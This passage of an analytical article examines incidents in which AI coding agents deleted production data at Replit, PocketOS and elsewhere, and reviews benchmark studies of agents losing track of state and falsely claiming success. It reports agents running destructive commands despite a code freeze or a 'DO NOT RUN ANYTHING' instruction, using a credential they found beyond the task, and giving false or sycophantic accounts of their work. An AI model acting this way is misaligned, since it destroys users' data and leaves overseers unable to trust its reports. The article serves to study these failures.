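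Some commenters wondered whether the same restrictions had made `mkdir` fail. This is plausible because the command tried to create a folder outside the project, but nobody in the discussion confirmed it. It is also possible that the error never reached the agent. One experienced user said he had seen coding agents that could not tell whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received only part of the output. If that happened here, the fault lies in the software that connects the agent to the command line rather than in the agent.

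Given these doubts, the evidence supports a narrower account than the usual retelling. The agent reported creating a folder that its user could not find, moved files assuming the folder existed, and could not get them back. This is reasonable evidence that the agent had a false belief about an earlier action, but it is unclear how the files disappeared.

A small change to the command would have helped in most versions of the story. A Slashdot reader pointed out that adding a backslash to the end of the target, as in `move foo bar\`, tells Windows the target must be a folder. If the folder is missing, the command fails with an error and the file stays where it was.

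### Similar stories from other users

Gupta ended his post by saying he was ready to pay for Claude because he wanted an AI that would not accidentally delete his files. Many of the replies on Hacker News came from people whose files Claude had deleted.

One user gave Claude a to-do list for a small project. Claude started on an item already marked as finished, deleted all the files in the relevant folder and began to write new ones. When the user asked why, Claude said it had thought the task was still open and had deleted the files it found in the folder. If that answer is accurate, Claude saw evidence that the work was already done and treated it as clutter. The constructed agent does much the same with its backups. But Claude gave this explanation after the event, and the user provides no transcript.

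A user of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, described something closer to a cascade. The agent mangled a file with a faulty edit, then announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. It could not reproduce the file because too little of the original remained by then in the text available to the model. The agent had acted as though that text still contained the whole file. Copilot can undo file changes, so the loss need not have been permanent.

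Another user posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a program's main source file while trying to remove one unused function. This time the agent noticed and ran an undo command. The user thought it was the wrong command for the situation, but it worked because he had told the agent, for other reasons, to save a version of the project after every terminal command.

Agents can also mistake success for failure. One commenter reported that Claude often had trouble reading the results of its own tests in a code editor. When the tests passed but the output did not come through, it assumed its work was wrong and tried several simpler versions. This mostly wastes time, but it could do more harm if the agent repeated a command that was safe to run only once.

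Given these stories, the problem is probably not limited to one company's product, but we can't estimate a failure rate from them. Nobody in the discussion counted the tasks that went well, and a thread about deleted files attracts people who have lost files. Several commenters lost little or nothing because they kept earlier versions of their code in git, a system for tracking changes, but people in that position rarely write a long public account. Published incidents therefore probably leave out most of the mistakes that someone quickly reversed, and overstate how serious a typical mistake is.

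## Incidents explained by the agent itself

Two of the best-known cases of an agent deleting a database happened on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026. Everyone involved agrees that the agents ran destructive commands. The usual explanation of why they did so comes largely from the agents' own answers to their users' questions after the damage. Neither case has a session transcript of the kind Wisp recovered.

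### Replit: a code freeze and some empty queries

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, tested it for several days in July 2025 and posted about his progress. The Stack (2025) reports that the agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also calls "production" a rather grand term for a project Lemkin had built so quickly.

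By the eighth day, Lemkin had complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He had also imposed a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without explicit permission. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the production database anyway.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) gives the command as `npm run db:push`. `npm run` starts whatever command the project has stored under the name that follows. In many projects, `db:push` changes the database's tables to match the code, and it can drop tables or columns that the code no longer mentions. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is hard to know exactly what the command did here. The agent reported the loss of records for 1,206 executives and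 at least 1,196 companies.

When questioned, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and Fortune reported that it linked the panic to empty query results. An empty result also misled the agent in the constructed example, so it would help to know when these queries ran. They may have come back empty for a harmless reason, such as a connection to the wrong database, and the agent may then have run `db:push` to repair a database that was fine. Or one of the agent's own earlier steps may have emptied the tables, and the agent may have made things worse by trying to fix a problem it did not know it had caused, which would be a cascade. Or `db:push` may have already run and emptied the tables, in which case the empty results cannot explain why the agent ran it.

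A log showing the times of the queries, the command and any earlier changes to the data would show which of the three versions is correct. The agent's statement that it panicked fits the first two equally well, and in the third, an agent that had confused the order of events could have written the same thing.

### The claim that rollback was impossible

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The blogger Jack Vanlightly calls this luck, since Lemkin got his data back only by going against the agent's advice.

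The agent may have made its claim about the rollback because it lacked information, though many headlines called the claim a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent did not have access to the proper internal documentation, according to LatestLY. The public documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback reverses "any database changes", but it also described the rollback as affecting the development environment, and the agent had deleted production data. The rollback evidently reached the data Lemkin needed because Replit had not yet automatically separated development and production data. Someone reading that page could reasonably have doubted whether a rollback would work, but the agent expressed no doubt.

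This false belief about a system the agent had already damaged could have made a recoverable loss permanent. A rollback returns the whole project to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything that came later. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would probably have started to rebuild the database by hand, and each day of rebuilding would have added to the work that a later rollback would discard. He might also have deleted the project and started again, since it apparently had nothing left to save.

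Trying the rollback took little time compared with rebuilding the data. If rebuilding would take 100 hours and testing the rollback takes 15 minutes, the test is worth the time when the rollback has more than a 0.25% chance of working, provided that the user first copies anything added since the checkpoint. With those numbers, Lemkin would have had good reason to check even if he had been 99% sure that the agent was right.

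Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found that it was wrong. He was probably referring to the agent's claim that the data was gone for good, since Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

### PocketOS: one request to delete a volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account of its accident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting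 a volume (a storage disk) at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that programs send with their requests. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

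Press accounts of the task differ. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Crane writes that the agent was working in staging and reached production through a token that nobody had given it for the job. His account is the better source, since TechSpot relies on his post.

The evidence for what the agent did is good because both sides of a bitter dispute agree on it. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same command as Crane and confirms that it deleted a production volume.

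There is much less evidence for what the agent believed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared between environments. This account is the main source for the now standard explanation that the agent misjudged what its request would affect. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* sensibly advises treating such details with caution, because the chatbot reported some of them about itself.

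The explanation is plausible, since an agent doing a staging task had no obvious reason to delete a production disk on purpose. But neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent got that volume's identifier. The agent may have misread a list and copied the wrong identifier, or PocketOS may have created a hazard by setting up staging and production to share a disk. The agent's answer is consistent with both possibilities.

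### Who was to blame

Crane blames Railway most. His main complaints are that its API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, that Railway kept backups where deleting the volume would delete them too, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. He also objects that Railway was inviting customers to connect AI agents to this system and had advertised a service for doing so the day before the accident.

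Railway accepts part of this. According to Abdelwahab, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. He disputes the point about tokens, saying that Railway offered ones limited to a single workspace or project and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

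The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical commentary on the case, helps to settle this disagreement. Its writer created a Railway token and found that its scope depends on where on the website the user starts. The narrowest kind can still do anything within one environment. Crane was therefore wrong that all tokens have the same reach, but a narrower one might not have protected him, because a token that could change web addresses in production could also have deleted production's volumes.

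Crane complains that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands and that they did not work. He lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The Daily WTF replies that Cursor's documentation clearly states that the only protection for tools from other companies is a requirement that a person approve each action, which users can switch off. This reply does not quite fit the accident, because the agent sent a web request from the command line rather than using a Railway tool inside Cursor. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as claiming that its guardrails can stop dangerous commands on the command line. That wording does not promise that they always will, and Crane does not say which approval settings PocketOS was using.

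Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time PocketOS got its data back (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

Critics also blamed Crane. The Daily WTF faults PocketOS for leaving a powerful token unsecured, for not reading the documentation on backups, and for relying on one company for both its live data and its recent backups. Some of this goes beyond the evidence. For example, The Daily WTF assumes the token was in the company's source code, but Crane says only that it was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says only that it was on the user's machine. The criticism about backups is hard to dispute, because PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old and Crane had not known that deleting a volume would delete its backups, although Railway's documentation said so.

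When people on social media told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane hadn't intended to give it access, but an agent that can read the files on a developer's computer can use any password stored in them. The Wisp agent reached production in much the same way, through a settings file that someone had left behind.

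### How PocketOS got its data back

For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company was still billing them.

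The recent data still existed. Railway keeps disaster backups apart from its main systems, and Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had only made the customer's backups "look unavailable" on the website. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on Sunday and that his team restored the data within 30 minutes.

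AWS also found a snapshot for DataTalks.Club that the customer could not see. In both cases, and at Replit, someone had good reason to think the data was gone when it still existed. An agent that queried Railway for backups that Saturday would have found none, as Crane did, and could have confidently told him that recovery was impossible.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane regards the agent's answer, which lists the rules it broke, as the most damning part of the story, and calls it "the agent on the record, in writing". The Daily WTF objects that a language model cannot confess to anything, because it only produces text that plausibly follows from its input. Even if models understand more than the writer allows, the objection is right that the answer is not the kind of evidence a confession would be.

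When a user asks a model why it ran a command, the model generates its answer from the conversation so far. That text includes the command and the rules, and it may also include reasoning the model wrote at the time, if the software has kept it. The calculation that made one command more likely than another was never written down, so the model has to supply a reason that fits.

The user's question also shapes the agent's answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated his sentence almost word for word, adding only that the freeze was "active". When he asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it answered 95. Live Science notes that models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what pleases the user, and an angry user who has just lost a database expects an apology.

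In the PocketOS confession, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. But the longest rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which change the saved history of a project's code, and the agent had not run one. It had deleted a disk, which is arguably worse, as the agent itself wrote, and surely against the spirit of the rule. Still, the agent confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover what it had done, and Crane then cited the confession as proof that the safeguard had failed.

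Bayes' rule helps show how little such an answer adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent accused of guessing admits to it 95% of the time if it guessed, and 80% of the time if it had checked and received a misleading result. The confession then favours guessing by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should afterwards be 54% sure that the agent guessed. To find the real ratio, researchers would have to accuse agents of mistakes they had not made and count how many confessed.

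*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests another way to test such explanations. An observer can say that an agent crossed a boundary because finishing the task mattered more to it, or that it stopped because it understood and respected the boundary. Either explanation sounds right afterwards, so neither tells us much about the cause. "Panicked" has the same weakness, because it describes what a person might have felt before doing something rash and would fit almost any rash command.

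In *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News discussion, one user argued that asking an agent "why did you do that" misunderstands how it works. Another replied by pointing to experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, some of whom gave confident but false reasons for their own actions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human testimony is reliable, but it doesn't make the agent's testimony any more reliable. Accident investigators do not rely on an operator's memory alone when they can get the logs.

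Some researchers hope to train models to give more honest accounts. Willison (2026) quotes a description of one such method, in which the model writes a second output, called a confession, and earns reward for it only if it is honest. This is quite different from asking an ordinary agent an accusing question. But even an honest agent can report only the mistakes it knows about. The Wisp agent told its user that it had changed nothing, and its record suggests that the agent itself relied on that statement. If so, an honest confession at that moment would have reported no mistakes.

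Statements an agent made before the damage, like those of the Wisp and DataTalks.Club agents, are better evidence than explanations it gave afterward. They show what the agent was telling its user while the user could still have stopped it, and anyone with the session file can compare them with the commands the agent ran.

An agent's confession can still be useful as a list of things to check. The Replit agent named a command that Replit could look for in its logs. The PocketOS agent raised the possibility that two environments shared a volume, which PocketOS or Railway could quickly look up. Neither check requires trusting the agent. There is usually nothing to compare an agent's claims about its motives with.

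### The incidents compared

The table compares the incidents with the three conditions for a cascade. It omits most of the short accounts from Hacker News, which have too little detail to classify, and the accident reported on Railway's forum, because the user did not mention an agent.

| Incident | Did the agent act on the system? | Did it hold a false belief about the result? | Did it take a further harmful action because of that belief? | Main evidence |
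|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisp | Yes, it wiped the database | Yes, it reported no changes | None reported | Session transcript and database records |
| Supabase project | Yes, it dropped 22 tables | Probably, for a few minutes | None reported | The developer's post |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, it replaced the state file | Yes, it took the file to cover only duplicates | Yes, it ran `terraform destroy` | The owner's account, with the agent's reason quoted |
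| Gemini CLI | Yes, it tried to create a folder | Probably, it assumed the folder existed | Probably, it moved the files | The user's analysis and parts of the output |
| Copilot user | Yes, it mangled a file | Unclear, the mistake may have been about its own copy of the text | Yes, it deleted the file, if the story is right | One forum comment |
| Replit | Yes, it ran `db:push` | Unclear, apart from the false claim about rollback | Unclear, but the rollback claim led to no known harm | The agent's answers and the user's posts |
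| PocketOS | Yes, it deleted a volume | None shown, its apparent mistake was about what the request would reach | None reported | The command, confirmed by both sides, and the agent's answer |

Only the DataTalks.Club incident clearly meets all three conditions. The Gemini CLI incident probably does too, but the case would be much stronger if the output of the command that should have created the folder were available. The PocketOS incident appears to have been a single mistaken request.

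That conclusion about PocketOS depends on what caused the credential mismatch. Crane writes only that the agent encountered it. If the agent had caused the mismatch, for example by changing a password earlier in the task, and then mistaken the resulting error for a fault in the volume, the deletion would have been the second step of a cascade. Nothing in Crane's or Railway's account suggests this, but neither describes what the agent did before the error. The Replit case is less certain, because the agent's explanation mentions empty queries and nobody has published when they ran.

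## What studies of failed runs show about how often agents lose track of state

Published incidents cannot show how often agents fail, because they leave out the uneventful runs. Researchers who test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable results, keep those runs too. Some researchers assign a cause to each failed run, and their counts give a rough idea of how often agents lose track of a system's state. The counts are much less useful for studying cascades, because a failed benchmark run usually ends in a wrong answer or an unfinished task.

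Three studies deal with lost state most directly. Wang and colleagues sorted failures on long tasks into seven categories. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in the exchange between an agent and the software around it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs | Who or what assigned the labels | Agreement between labellers |
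|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | Websites, shell commands, database questions, a simulated robot | 3,132, of which 1,995 failed | A language model | 0.84 between the model and one person, 0.61 between two people (40 runs) |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 | Airline and retail service, files, customer records, medical records | 142 failed runs | The researchers | None reported |
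| Advani, main test | Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline, retail and telecom customer service | 9,876, of which 1,730 failed | A search for set phrases | 0.86 between the search and a person (200 runs) |

The agreement figures are values of kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The language model that Wang and colleagues used matched one of their human labellers better than the two humans matched each other. The researchers had calibrated the model beforehand, so its labels may reflect one person's way of assigning them.

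### What the studies count as lost state

Wang and colleagues' "environment" category combines outside disturbances, such as a slow network or an unexpected pop-up, with an agent's failure to notice whether the system has changed. An agent may believe that a command worked when it did not, or miss a change that did happen. Both earlier examples, the overlooked permission error and the edit to the wrong person's profile, are failures of this second kind. In the robot example, a faulty gripper keeps dropping a block, and the agent never looks again to see where it is. In the database example, someone renames the columns and the agent keeps writing queries for the old layout. Some queries fail, but others run and return wrong answers.

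Another category, "history error accumulation", covers early mistakes that later steps build on. In one example, a database agent creates an intermediate table and forgets to leave out deleted records, so every figure it later calculates from that table is too high. In another, a web agent keeps repeating a click that failed. In a third, a robot starts on the wrong part of its task and carries on from there. This category is the closest to a cascade, although the later steps in these examples waste time or spoil a result without destroying anything.

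Song and colleagues use a narrower category, "state awareness failure", for an agent that is wrong about its current position in the system. In their file-system tests, agents often misidentified the folder they were working in and ran file operations in the wrong place. As in the PocketOS case, the agents were wrong about what their actions would affect. The category does not cover an agent that knows where it is but is wrong about what its last command did.

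### How often agents were wrong about where they were

State awareness failures made up 23% of GPT-4.1's failures on the file-system tasks, 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's, and 10% of o3's. OpenAI has since superseded all three models, so the percentages are mainly useful as evidence that the problem was once common enough to find in a small sample.

The 23% comes from a very small sample. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 failed 13 of 30 file-system tasks, and 3 of those 13 failures make up the 23%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 50%. The share of all tasks is also useful, since a share of failures can be high even for an agent that rarely fails. GPT-4.1 failed for this reason on 3 of the 30 file-system tasks and on none of the 120 tasks in the other four areas.

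Some false beliefs, however, are counted in other categories. In the medical tasks, the tool that fetched a patient's records returned only part of the list by default. Agents often mistook this for the whole list and worked from an incomplete history. Song and colleagues classify these cases as navigation failures because the agent did not find everything it needed. Navigation failures accounted for 10 of GPT-4.1's 11 failures on the medical tasks.

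### How often agents failed to notice a change

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, environment failures made up 17.3% of failed runs on shell tasks and 11.3% on websites. On shell tasks, they made up 44.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, while the other model tested, GPT-5-mini, failed mostly because it planned badly or because earlier text had dropped out of its record.

Some of these failures involve no false belief, because the category also includes outside disturbances. The two can be hard to separate, as one of the shell examples shows. The agent lists a folder, asks which folder it is in, and runs `echo "test"`, which should print "test". All three commands return nothing. The connection to the terminal was presumably broken, and the run would probably have failed whatever the agent believed.

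We can't learn much about lost state from the robot and database tests. Planning errors made up 94.9% of the robot failures, but the agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't notice a dropped block. It could still lose track of its own plan. In one example, it sends an arm to pick up a second cube while the arm is still holding the first. The database agent wrote queries to answer questions, so it made no changes that it had to track.

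Accumulated errors account for 0.1% of the failures on shell tasks, which works out to one run, and for none elsewhere. This doesn't mean that errors rarely build up.

The published shares add up to 100%, so each run apparently received only one label, although Wang and colleagues write that a run can fit several categories. Their labelling rule favours the cause closest to the point where the run went wrong. An accumulated error always begins as something else, such as a misread message or a bad plan, so the run is likely to be labelled with that earlier mistake.

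One shell example comes close to the constructed case. An agent wrote a list of files to a text file, a command that prints nothing on the screen. It then created a folder, which also prints nothing, and answered that there were no files. It had taken the lack of output to mean that the folder was empty. Its next step was only to report a number, so the mistake did no harm. In a shopping example, an agent adds a detergent to a wish list, confirms that it is there, looks up an old order, and then sets out to add a detergent again. Repeating the step does little harm on a wish list, but it would matter with a payment. Wang and colleagues say they composed web examples like this one from patterns that other researchers had reported, so these examples are better as illustrations than as evidence.

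The shares also seem to be only approximate. Adding up the shares for each type of task gives about 1,020 planning errors among the 1,995 failures, but adding up the shares for each model gives about 1,140. One caption lists two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the main text has GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Whether longer tasks change the mix

Wang and colleagues made tasks longer by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks, and success rates fell sharply. On the robot tasks, the GPT model's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest, and Claude's fell from 96% to 4%.

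The paper also claims that planning and memory problems become the dominant kinds of failure as tasks grow. This is plausible, since a longer record gives an agent more chances to overlook something it read early on. But the researchers report the share of each kind of failure by task type and by model, and not by task length. Their results therefore provide much stronger evidence that success falls as tasks grow than that the causes of failure change, and they don't show whether agents miss more changes to the system as a task goes on.

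### Claims of success that the system contradicts

The largest count is of false successes, where an agent reports that a task succeeded but the state of the system shows that it did not. Advani used published runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark where simulated customers ask an agent to change a flight, return a purchase or repair a phone connection. A program compares the system's final state with the correct one.

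Advani searched the agent's last message for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. A failed run with a claim and no admission counted as a false success. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) were false successes, 753 contained an admission, and 361 were ambiguous. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the two Claude models at around 30% to 35%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

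For a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed", the relevant figure is how often such messages are wrong. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs. If all of those runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false.

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where some agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so the count didn't require searching for phrases. Of the failed runs with a verdict, 75.8% were marked "success". About 71% of all "success" verdicts were false. The models were much older (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), and the count covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. False success made up a larger share of failures on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). On the easiest tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success had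 typically made fewer calls than those that reported failure, which suggests they stopped too soon.

In tau2-bench, false successes made up 3% of failures on telecom tasks, compared with 45% on airline tasks and about 47% on retail tasks. Advani suggests this is because the simulated telecom customer can also check and change things, but cautions that a single such domain can't settle the question. The search phrases may have contributed to the gap, since several mention refunds, bookings and orders, but they can't explain all of it. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be only about 21%.

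These figures overstate how often agents were wrong about the system. Suppose a customer asks for a morning flight and the agent books an evening one, then writes that the reservation has been changed. The run fails and the message matches a search phrase, but the message is true. The agent misunderstood the request but was right about the state of the database. Pakhomov and colleagues found similar errors in AgentCE-Bench, where the tool returned a successful receipt after storing the wrong values exactly as the agent had given them.

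A claim in the last message also comes too late to mislead the agent in that run, though it can still mislead a customer or another agent that takes over the work. A cascade within one run requires a false belief that arises while the agent still has actions to take, and Advani did not count those beliefs separately.

### Counts from later in 2026

Other studies have also found that agents often claim success when they have failed. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering work, analyses 3,366 failed runs. The agent declared the task complete in 49% of them and declared failure in 5%, and most of the rest ran out of turns. When the agent gave a verdict, it therefore wrongly claimed to have finished about nine times in ten. These false claims were more common when agents worked from a command line (61% of failures) than through windows and menus (37%), where they more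 often ran out of turns. But an engineering design can be wrong for many reasons, so these figures have the same limitation as Advani's.

In one setup in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), premature claims of completion ended 1.6% of all runs, while the comparable figure for tau2-bench is 6%. That setup also stopped 22.7% of runs because the agent had left out a required progress marker, and some of those might have ended in a false claim if they had continued.

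*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks such as cancellations and refunds, has the most relevant recent count of failures linked to losing track of state during a run. On average, 79.9% of failures involved trouble with tools, and for Claude Opus 5 the share was 96.4%. This category covers agents that failed to recover from an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, "sometimes continuing as if actions succeeded". Agents that continue this way are acting on the kind of false belief that can start a cascade, but the study does not count them separately from ordinary failures to recover. In another 10.3% of failures, the agent changed the system successfully but left it in the wrong state.

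Shares like these depend heavily on how researchers label the runs. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run, so the shares for its seven categories add up to about 445%, or more than four labels per run on average. Missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to the system appear in 95.4% of the failures, and poor verification in 59.2%. The gap between that 59.2% and the 17.3% from the shell tasks doesn't show that agents have become worse at noticing changes, because the tasks differ and the shell-task study had to choose a single cause for each failure.

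*RoboQuest* (2026) applies a similar analysis to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, acting as robots that must search for hidden information. It labels the first mistake that the agent never repaired. One of its categories is the "side effect", in which an action works but disturbs something important, as when a robot tips a mug to read its label and spills the balls inside. Side effects are closer to the damage in real incidents than wrong answers are. But they don't prove that the agent held a false belief, because a robot can see the balls on the floor and still fail to pick them up.

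### Whether anyone has counted cascades

None of these studies measures how often an agent takes a destructive step because it is wrong about the result of an earlier step. Some researchers have counted cases of destruction, usually without recording what the agent believed.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), which tests agents on several database systems, comes closest to measuring how often agents lose track of state. Agents permanently lost data in 1.9% to 12.0% of trials on the main tasks, depending on the model. These rates are worrying for anyone considering giving an agent access to a production system, but they are not estimates for ordinary work. The researchers had planted at least one powerful credential, which an agent used to delete a whole database. The totals also combine losses with different causes, such as writing too broad a deletion command and deleting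 a table in the mistaken belief that it had always been empty.

*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain servers, reports far fewer cases. Its reviewers flagged three destructive file operations in 515 trials with action logs, but the review was not exhaustive, so three is a minimum. In one, an agent deleted live data from one copy of a Cassandra database, which keeps copies on several machines. In another, an agent wiped a machine to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. Either action could be a reasonable repair if the other copies were intact, or a disaster if they were not, so it matters what the agent knew about them.

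Collections of real incidents show what kinds of damage agents cause, but not how often they cause it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of harm to file systems, including deliberate attacks. Deletions account for 39% and harmful writes for 44%. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. In one report, an agent corrupted a settings file while installing a server and then deleted the file, losing all the server settings. That would be a cascade if the agent deleted the file because it misjudged what it had just done, but we can't tell from a one-line summary.

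*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, some from tests and some from real use. Data loss was the most common harm in real use, occurring in 32 of 72 cases. The catalogue attributes 25 of the 199 incidents to a "wrong target", including the DataTalks.Club deletion. That label is accurate, but it omits the replaced state file, which is what makes the incident a cascade. Finding out how many of the other 24 were also cascades would require rereading them.

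Multiplying the rate at which agents lose track of state by the rate at which they take destructive actions would give a poor estimate of how often cascades happen. The figures come from different agents and tasks, and an agent that has lost track of the system is probably more likely than others to destroy something. Measuring the rate directly would require a log of every destructive action, the state of the system just before it, and what the agent had written about that state. It would also require many runs. If cascades happened in one run in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, while a company whose agents completed 10,000 similar tasks a month could expect about ten a month.

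## Experiments that make the agent's record disagree with the world

Labelling a finished run does not show what made it fail. Someone who finds a misleading receipt early in a transcript and a wrong answer at the end can't tell whether the receipt caused the wrong answer or the task was too hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make this objection to several studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that researchers should stop an agent partway through a task, change only the history it reads, and let it continue from the same point.

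Both of them also worked on *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, which applies this method. Its tasks are not destructive, but it directly tests how agents behave when their records are wrong.

### Freezing a run

Pakhomov and colleagues freeze a run by saving the agent's record and the state of the world, here a database or a grid. They can then restart the run from that point as often as they like. They change the record alone by editing one call or receipt, or by adding one note. They change the world alone by loading a different copy of the database and leaving the record as it was. A language model then continues the run, and a program scores the final state of the world, regardless of what the agent claims about it.

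The restored copy has to behave like the original run, and comparing saved files is not enough to show that it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 frozen states of AgentCE-Bench, the grid-filling benchmark, with its tools set to fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the restoration. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved files left out the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

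For the main experiments, Pakhomov and colleagues compared five restored copies with an uninterrupted run. All six ended identically in each of the 200 test states on AgentCE-Bench and the 20 on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps.

### A receipt that contradicts the database

In the AppWorld experiment, GPT-5.5 started each task, and the researchers stopped it at the first call that successfully changed an app's data, such as creating an email draft, as long as the task was unfinished and the call was not a login. They tried one task from each of 70 families of similar tasks and found a usable stopping point in 65.

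They then independently varied the message the agent saw and the state of the database. The message was either the app's own success message or an error stating that "no application data was changed". The database was as it had been either just before the call or just after it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from every combination, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

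| Receipt | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.46% | 48.85% |
| Failure | 45.38% | 38.46% |

A success receipt lowered the success rate by 17 points when the write was missing and raised it by 10 points when the write was there. The researchers measure this reversal with an interaction, which is the effect of a success receipt in one world minus its effect in the other:

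(48.85 − 38.46) − (28.46 − 45.38) = 10.39 + 16.92 = 27.31 points

The same calculation with percentages rounded to whole numbers gives (49 − 38) − (28 − 45) = 28 points. The extra point comes from rounding 48.85 up and 38.46 down. The 97.5% confidence interval runs from 14 to 42 points, so the existence of the reversal is much more certain than its size.

The interaction is also the sum of the drops caused by the two false receipts. Agents scored 17 points lower with a false success receipt than with a true failure receipt, and 10 points lower with a false failure receipt than with a true success receipt. Agents with a true receipt did about equally well in the two worlds (45% and 49%), so losing the write did little harm as long as the agent knew about it.

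A completed write with a failure receipt resembles the Wisp case, because in both the agent read that nothing had changed when something had. At Wisp, though, the agent wrote the false statement itself, and the unnoticed change was the loss of a database rather than a step the user wanted.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The next table shows by how many points a success receipt changed each model's success rate. It uses the tasks each model completed, which cover 63 families for Grok 4.6 and all 65 for the others.

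| Model | Write missing | Write present | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −26.2 | +13.1 | 39.2 (23.1 to 56.2) |
| GPT-5 | −10.0 | +5.4 | 15.4 (0.8 to 30.8) |
| GPT-5 mini | −14.6 | +9.2 | 23.9 (14.6 to 33.9) |
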